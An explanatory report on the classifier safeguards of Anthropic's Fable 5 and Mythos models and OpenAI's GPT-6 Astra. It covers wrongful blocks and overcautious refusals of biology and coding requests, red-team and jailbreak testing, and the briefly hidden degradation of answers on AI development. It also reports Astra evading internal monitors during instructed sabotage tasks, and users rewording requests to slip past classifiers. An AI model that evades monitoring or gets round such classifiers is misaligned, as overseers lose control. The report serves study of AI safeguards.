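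If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Combining the probe with the separate classifier improves accuracy because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the protected model's internal state, while the classifier uses the text.

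The researchers compared four designs. Paid red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (two older classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
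|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final design with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final design with the compute-heavy exchange classifier, but the final design still uses only about a twenty-ninth as much compute as the two older classifiers.

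The improvement in wrongful refusals is less clear. The paper compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore seems to come from something other than the probe and the cascade. These rates also include justified refusals.

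The security results are encouraging but rest on few cases. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. None of their attacks on the final design got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The paid red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

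Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards on this design, but the paper's figures don't apply to them. The researchers tested the final design on weapons questions while it guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they measured its refusal rate in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Fable 5's safeguards cover whole fields of work and at launch activated in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates measure different things, but Fable 5's is higher mostly because Anthropic deliberately chose to block more. Later releases have blocked less. TechSpot reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives, and in early testing of Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about a further 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. A lower count of blocks doesn't measure how many of the newly allowed requests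 were harmless, so interpreting it also requires robustness tests.

### What a fallback leaves in place

Unlike a refusal, a fallback still gives the user whatever help the weaker model can provide, so the protection is limited by the gap between the two models. If the stronger model succeeds at a harmful task with probability *s*, the weaker one with probability *w*, and the classifiers catch a share *c* of the attempts, the safeguards lower the success rate by *c* × (*s* − *w*). Even a perfect classifier therefore achieves little if the fallback model is nearly as good at the task.

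Readers can estimate this gap for cybersecurity from the June system card, because Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same tests.

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Build a full working exploit from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench | Advance through 16 stages of exploiting a V8 flaw (share reached) | 78% | 40% | 38 |
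| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw and gain at least the power to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The gap is widest in the Firefox test. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that into a complete exploit, while Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 trials. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, including the process sandbox, which confines code that has broken in, so an exploit that succeeds there would need more work to succeed against a real user. The test still measures the skill that Anthropic most wants to withhold, and the fallback removes most of that skill.

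On CyberGym the fallback removes very little, so an attacker who wants to reproduce a known flaw in unpatched software gets nearly as much help from Opus 4.8. The pattern seems to continue in newer models. Anthropic reported in the system card for the 5.1 models that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including Firefox 147 and ExploitBench. But when Anthropic tested whether models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

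These scores may overstate what a user gets after a fallback, because Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off and Opus 4.8 normally has some cyber safeguards. The scores also show why a newer fallback model is not always an improvement. Each stronger Opus model gives honest users better answers but also narrows the gap, which may be why Fable 5.2 still sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

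Blocking every flagged request, as the API does by default, would add little protection, because Opus 4.8 is open to the public and a blocked user can take the same request there. The fallback mainly saves honest users that step.

The gap is harder to measure in biology. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that its scientists, in blind comparisons, preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This suggests a real difference in research ability, but it doesn't show how much less help a weapon-maker would get from Opus, which is what matters for the safeguard.

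Anthropic concluded from its cyber tests that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the classifiers catching the request. In support, the launch post reports that Fable 5 made no progress on any of Anthropic's cyber evaluations when set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Blocking was the right setting for this test because any progress would have had to come from Fable itself.

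But the requests in that test were openly about hacking, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised cyber work very reliably, which matters because most people who ask for it will not disguise it. The test didn't estimate *c* for a skilled attacker, and red-teamers who did try to evade the safeguards had some success.

### Refusal training and the analysis of stored data

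The classifiers are the main barrier in the public version, but the underlying model's refusal training may still stop a harmful request that both classifiers miss. Anthropic's automated assessment before launch, which counted cooperation with misuse as one form of misaligned behaviour, found that Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Refusal training is limited because the model has to help with a great deal of ordinary security work and often can't tell who is asking.

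Anthropic also analyses usage afterwards, because some misuse, such as a decomposition attack, becomes visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, it has therefore kept all prompts to and answers from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, including those that pass through other companies' cloud platforms. Automated systems check the stored data for harmful content. Anthropic says it will use the data only for safety, will not train models on it, and logs each time a person views it. It also says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. It may keep data longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal requirement.

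After a model gives a harmful answer, retained records let Anthropic identify the account, close it and train the classifiers on the jailbreak that worked, but they cannot take back the answer. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who needs many attempts leaves more records, so the classifiers and the stored records are more useful together than either would be alone.

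Many businesses disliked the new policy, since some had used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes their complaints and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system Anthropic announced in response alongside those two models. The system keeps the monitored records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic claims that it is as private as storing nothing and still leads the field in preventing misuse.

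The system is arriving in phases from autumn 2026. Until a customer can use it, Anthropic allows eligible organisations to use Fable with no retention for their own internal applications, according to its help page *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still screen this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But Anthropic loses much of its ability to connect suspicious requests that the same customer makes several days apart. The risk is probably modest while the exception covers only known organisations and their internal work. It will grow if Anthropic extends the option, as planned, to more products built on Claude, whose makers may offer it to their own business customers.

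### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra with similar components but seems to rely more on the model's own refusals. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse followed by action against the people responsible. Some of the classifiers use the model's activations, and OpenAI added these classifiers for the previous generation, GPT-5.6. For Astra, it worked further on refusals and on recognising misuse that extends over several conversations.

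On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and unlike Anthropic's blocking-mode test, the test involved attempts at evasion. But the set is OpenAI's own, and a determined attacker can keep trying until something works. The percentages also can't be compared with any of Anthropic's, because the two companies used different requests and counted different things.

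OpenAI's 2025 systems also used two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checked only whether a conversation concerned a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which used more compute, then examined the content. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. A topic filter is simpler to build, but it has to send every ordinary biology question to the second stage, and it may miss a question whose topic is disguised.

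The public version of Astra handles flagged requests differently from Fable. *Path to Astra* warns that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and it mentions no fallback to a weaker model. A false alarm may therefore disrupt an honest user's work more on Astra than on Fable. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use Astra at launch for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits.

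OpenAI also varies the safeguards among public users. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse them a wider range of dual-use help. As with the restricted version, the answer depends partly on who is asking. This works only while OpenAI can connect a user's past conduct to the current account, and someone who opens a new account may start with a clean record.

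OpenAI designed a further safeguard for the danger that Astra itself will exceed its authority, whether or not the user intends any harm. Whenever the public model uses tools, a monitor examines its reasoning and actions for signs of this. If the monitor finds a problem, a user of ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) may have to review the action before the work continues, while a task running through the API stops. The monitor might also interrupt an attack that the other safeguards had missed. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection by the company's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

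## How the blocked subjects are chosen and where the lines are drawn

Fable 5's classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced AI models. Within each subject, Anthropic had to decide how close a request may come to something harmful before the classifiers block it. Anthropic justifies the blocks on cybersecurity and biology by the danger of misuse. Its reasons for blocking distillation and AI development combine safety, competition and national security. The block on AI development caused a public dispute within hours of the launch.

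### Four tests for blocking a subject

Four considerations recur in Anthropic's launch post and its August explanation of the biology safeguards: the model gives uplift in the subject, it could contribute to grave harm, useful and harmful requests look alike, and some people are motivated enough to try to get around the safeguards.

The case for blocking a subject is weaker if a search engine gives the same answers, because the block then inconveniences honest users and barely hinders attackers. It is also weaker if harmful requests are easy to recognise, because the model can refuse them without anyone blocking the harmless requests around them. Illegality alone doesn't justify a block. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary scams, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers block some activities of this kind.

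Cybersecurity passes all four tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and criminals can make money from that skill. The model can also carry out other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving between machines on a network, so the classifiers cover those too. The gravity of the harm is harder to judge, because Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, for models that help with known techniques but need human input for large operations. It added the extra blocks anyway because the model was approaching the higher tier, where a model can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

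In biology, Anthropic widened its earlier block on weapons questions because newer models can do more real laboratory science and because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that such groups exist. The assessment judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Useful and harmful work overlap unusually often in this field. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier given only their questions might reasonably have flagged them as attempts to make a poison.

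### Distillation and frontier AI development

Distillation fits the tests less neatly because the harm is indirect. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and it fears that the copies would lack safeguards. Rivals clearly have a motive, and a question asked for distillation may look like any other. But grave harm would follow only if a rival trained a capable model and released it without adequate safeguards, and someone then misused it. Copying would also hurt Anthropic's business even if the rival were careful about safety, so the company has a commercial reason to block distillation as well.

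The block on frontier AI development is less closely tied to the tests. The classifiers target a few kinds of work, such as building pretraining pipelines (the systems for the first and largest stage of training) and designing AI chips. In its June system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It also says it is uncertain how severe those risks are, a doubt it did not express to a comparable degree about a biological attack.

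The test of look-alike requests hardly applies when a rival laboratory asks for help with a training pipeline. In cybersecurity, the worry is that an attacker will pose as a defender, but a rival laboratory doesn't need to disguise itself. Anthropic objects to the work itself when a competitor does it, and its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, however safe they are.

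An Anthropic spokesperson gave a further reason, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that lead, for instance by optimising an adversary's chips. This is a recognisable national security aim, but it is more about which countries lead in AI than about preventing any particular harmful act.

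Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued that the policy fails by its own standards. Anthropic still uses its best model for frontier research, so blocking everyone else widens Anthropic's lead without stopping the frontier from advancing. Howard proposed the reverse, that the laboratory with the top model agree not to use it for frontier work while everyone else may. Anthropic has said that it fears progress by developers with weaker safeguards more than its own, which is an answer to Howard, but one that persuades only people who already trust Anthropic to be the more careful developer.

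In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Anthropic may legitimately keep rivals from using its models this way, and suspected a mixture of safety and competitive motives. That seems right for both distillation and AI development. The safety argument is stronger for distillation, because Anthropic can point to actual attempts and a specific danger.

### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

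At launch, Anthropic planned to enforce the block on AI development without telling the user. For the other three subjects, a flagged request went visibly to Opus 4.8. For frontier AI development, Fable itself would answer, but less well. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original wording of the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three possible methods:

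- altering the prompt;
- using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The passage was in a 319-page document, but researchers found it within hours of the release on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist,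 complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. His example probably overstates the reach of a safeguard aimed at pretraining and chip design, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not have checked whether the safeguard was the cause.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now fall back visibly, as they do in the other three subjects.

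Anthropic gave an engineering reason for first hiding the safeguard, in an explanation quoted by thezvi. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the classifier has to block a wider area, which catches more innocent users. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no signal, so it can be narrow and rarely affects anyone by mistake. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives until it had improved the classifiers.

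The reasoning about probing is sound, but it covers only the users whose answers Anthropic would have weakened. As thezvi pointed out, far more users would worry that their answers were being weakened. They would suspect every odd answer about machine learning and have no way to check. A visible block wastes some time, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may put it into code or an experiment, believing it to be Fable's best work. Some people might accept that risk in a safeguard against an adversary with a bioweapon. It is much harder to accept for a subject where Anthropic itself is unsure how serious the danger is.

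The reversal didn't satisfy everyone. Willison welcomed the end of the hidden safeguards but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Harmless, ambiguous and harmful requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into three zones. Harmless requests include ordinary programming. Ambiguous requests clearly concern security but could serve defence, such as a search for vulnerabilities. Harmful requests are plainly dangerous, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Fable's classifiers aim to block the ambiguous and harmful zones, and they also block the nearest part of the harmless zone as a safety margin.

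The margin helps catch harmful requests that look milder than they are, which a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would let through. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who tricks the classifier into allowing slightly more than it should may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

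In July, Anthropic published a more detailed scheme for cybersecurity with four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
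| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic assigns activities to the top tier by asking whether they help attackers much more than defenders. It concedes that this test doesn't always give a clear answer. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and extracting data, but Anthropic prohibits both because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk tier, only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish legitimate work from crime, so Anthropic handles these activities through its access programmes.

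The boundary for finding vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do. Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, but wants requests blocked when only Fable can find the flaw. This applies the uplift test within a single subject, so Fable should be allowed to find more flaws as other models improve. The rule is awkward to enforce because a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

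### How the cyber line moved

Anthropic first made the cyber safeguards stricter. When it restored Fable 5 on 1 July after the suspension, it added a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5.1, released in September, moved the line the other way by letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 already did. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. The new rule appears to depend on whether the user supplies source code or a binary, which a classifier can check much more easily than the old test of how difficult a flaw is.

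Results in the same system card support allowing users to search for flaws while blocking them from building exploits. In the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model was no better at finding flaws. It was better at exploiting them, taking full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In the Firefox test, it built working exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. By the uplift test, blocking source-code searches on Fable 5.1 would have frustrated defenders while denying attackers little that they couldn't already get from Opus 5.

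The distinction between source code and binaries does not reliably separate defenders from attackers, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, including the Linux kernel and most of the Firefox browser. An attacker could also find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit by hand or with a different model. Anthropic accepts some of this risk because it shares the security community's long-standing view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly.

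Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit development and the rest of the high-risk tier for the public. In Anthropic's own test of coverage, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples. They also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers had, though more than Opus 5's. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that improvement may come from the policy change, since a classifier that no longer has to block source-code searches has fewer chances to block harmless requests by mistake.

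OpenAI draws a similar line for the public version of GPT-6 Astra, where the block on creating exploits would exclude even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real without doing damage. This is a significant obstacle for honest researchers, because a maintainer who receives many reports will want proof before spending time on one. The lowest tier of Anthropic's access programme meets part of this need.

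Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI was so cautious because Astra, during testing, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into one attack. OpenAI also said the model could do such work on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

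### How the biology line moved

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

People soon began joking about the block. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

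On 7 August, Anthropic introduced the retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Patients could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, students about biology for their courses, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

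Anthropic therefore narrowed the safety margin and left the ambiguous zone blocked. The change behind the large percentage mainly helped people whose questions were never close to dangerous, and a virologist would have noticed little difference. Anthropic didn't say what share of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes.

### Doubts about the biology risk judgement

Anthropic based its decision to keep professional biology blocked on its assessment of what the model can do, and that assessment is open to criticism. The company's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

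Anthropic treats its Mythos models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it called the judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and errors that only an expert would catch.

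Independent reviewers of the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the conclusion depended too heavily on a few people's opinions. In Anthropic's September card, two of three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, no better than textbooks or a simple web search. With so few raters, one more expert on either side could change the overall assessment.

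One exercise in the card seems to point towards CB-2. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, and Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The exercise shows a model partly replacing scarce expertise, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about. It doesn't refute Anthropic's judgement, because the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed, and defending a crop is a different task from building a weapon.

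The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little compute on an automated RNA sequence design test, and so underestimated its ability. Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had reported no independent review for biology comparable to those for other risks, such as automated AI research, where it had given outside evaluators access to the model. Outside organisations helped build and run several of the biology tests, but that is different from checking Anthropic's conclusion.

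Anthropic partly answers these objections in the card. It says it is somewhat uncertain of its judgement, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 even though it thought the model had not crossed the threshold. A mistake about CB-2 would therefore not by itself loosen the public version's safeguards. It would matter more when Anthropic decides how many life scientists may use Mythos with reduced safeguards and how seriously to take a biology jailbreak.

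### The cost of wrongful blocks

Even an accurate classifier produces far more wrong flags than right ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 99 correct flags and 49,995 wrong ones. A better classifier that caught the same 99% but cut the wrong flags by 85% would still raise about 7,500 wrong ones.

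| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 49,995 | about 7,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Wrong flags for each correct one | about 505 | about 76 |

After the improvement, nearly 99 of every 100 flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless sessions. A reviewer therefore can't treat a flag as strong evidence of bad intent, and a developer that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

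Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Before the cut, the blocks are worthwhile if stopping one harmful session prevents more than about 505 times the harm that one wrongful block causes. That is easy to believe for a session that might contribute to an epidemic, but much less obvious for one that would have produced a routine security scan. The gravity test should therefore determine how wide the margin is as well as which subjects are blocked. A wide margin is easier to defend around biology than around AI development.

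The example is simplified, and nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions are harmful. The companies may not know either. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% covered all subjects and included correct flags, while its 85% reduction applied only to biology. The real total therefore fell by less than the example suggests. Anthropic gave no catch rate for the biology classifier before or after the change. The example also counts every flag on a harmless session as a mistake, although Anthropic blocks some legitimate virology on purpose because it can't tell who is asking.

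The 99% catch rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account, but repeated attempts still raise the risk.

How much a wrongful block harms a user depends on what the user gets instead. thezvi argued that people should compare Fable, which fell back to Opus in 5% of sessions, with Opus alone rather than with a Fable that fell back in 1%. If Anthropic had waited for better classifiers, users would have had Opus all the time. For most users this is a good defence of the launch, since they gained a stronger model for nearly everything they did.

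This defence is weaker for people who work in a blocked subject. A molecular biologist may be blocked on almost every serious question, so the public release gives them little that Opus doesn't. An interruption in the middle of a long task can also do more harm than one weaker answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

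Some users adapt by changing their wording. thezvi quotes one person who claimed to get help with research on the inner workings of AI models by mentioning safety every few words and never using the word "improve", and another who had removed every mention of adversaries and red-teaming from a project. These posts may have been partly jokes. But if honest users learn to avoid suspicious words, their requests become harder to tell apart from those of attackers who do the same, and the next classifier has to be trained on wording that both groups have disguised.

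## What counts as a broken safeguard: the Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and let through a request they should have blocked. One such mistake led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. Officials considered the failure a threat to national security, though Anthropic thought it was minor. The AI industry had no agreed way to measure how serious it was.

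### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they let a user do. A minor jailbreak produces an answer that the classifiers would normally block but that is very unlikely to help an attacker. The request usually falls within the safety margin. The two higher grades are the narrow harmful jailbreak, which allows one harmful task, and the universal jailbreak, which allows a whole class of harmful tasks.

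In cybersecurity, a minor jailbreak might reveal a flaw that an ordinary scanner would also have found. A narrow harmful jailbreak might yield only a working exploit for one kind of software. A universal jailbreak would help with most stages of an attack, against targets the user chooses.

Anthropic also gives its lowest grade, minor, to jailbreaks that sometimes work on ambiguous requests, such as a request to search for vulnerabilities.

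Testers also differ on how much harmful behavior a jailbreak must unblock to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's looser definition is a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Poireault reported that Anthropic and its industry partners were working on a standard definition. Until developers agree on one, two testers who report finding no universal jailbreak can mean somewhat different things.

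### How testers attacked the safeguards

Before the launch, several groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They included Anthropic's teams, private organisations, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

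Anthropic said in its launch post that its bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organisations looked for one that would work on long agentic tasks and had also found none by the launch. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing period.

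Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested. But each request was a single message, and a real attacker can send follow-up messages.

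Anthropic tested persistence with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task and could start again after a block. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, though one of these, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Anthropic warned that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative of real attacks. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the live system on more complex and realistic tasks. This wording suggests that the automated attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

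FAR.AI's July tests are more useful for comparing developers because they covered four companies' models under the same conditions. FAR.AI collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
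| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last two figures are lower limits, since FAR.AI's search ended without finding anything.

But Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak test, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The classifiers around each model may stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming on Astra when it published the figures.

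The two results for Sol can both be correct. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked across most of a domain, while OpenAI counted individual requests, and OpenAI may have chosen harder ones.

### What a test that finds nothing can show

The bug bounty's result makes it unlikely that testers find universal jailbreaks at a rate above three per 1,000 hours. If they find them at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is exp(−1,000*r*), which is about 5% when *r* is 0.003.

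Finding nothing does not rule out a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, testers would find nothing in 1,000 hours about 37% of the time, while 100 attackers each working 40 hours a week would expect four successes in the first week. These numbers are illustrative, because the real rate depends on skill and changes as the developer fixes weaknesses. But a search can fail even when a larger group would probably succeed, and Anthropic had released the model to hundreds of millions of people.

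The bounty is better evidence for the weaker claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find, and Anthropic claimed little more than this.

AISI's partial progress is more informative than the bounty's empty result, because a skilled team that gets partway quickly might get further with more time. Outside experts had already found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's earlier two-stage design that the paid red-teamers had missed.

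FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Its result shows that Fable 5 withstands combinations of published techniques, but not how the model would fare against a new one. OpenAI reports that its intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, and that it improved GPT-5.6's protection against them. OpenAI may have fixed those weaknesses before FAR.AI tested the released model, so both findings can be true. But a developer that searches harder, with better access, can evidently find weaknesses that a standard set of attacks would miss.

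How long an attacker keeps trying matters, as well as how much effort the attack takes. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found in its own tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The finding is about models in general, so it doesn't show how much Fable's safeguards weaken.

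Each result also applies only to the version tested, and outside testers don't always get the next one. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its September release, although it gave access to similar US organisations. This was reportedly the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The report concerned the restricted version, but AISI's exclusion matters because it was the only tester named in the launch post as having made progress against Fable 5.

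### From release to return, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

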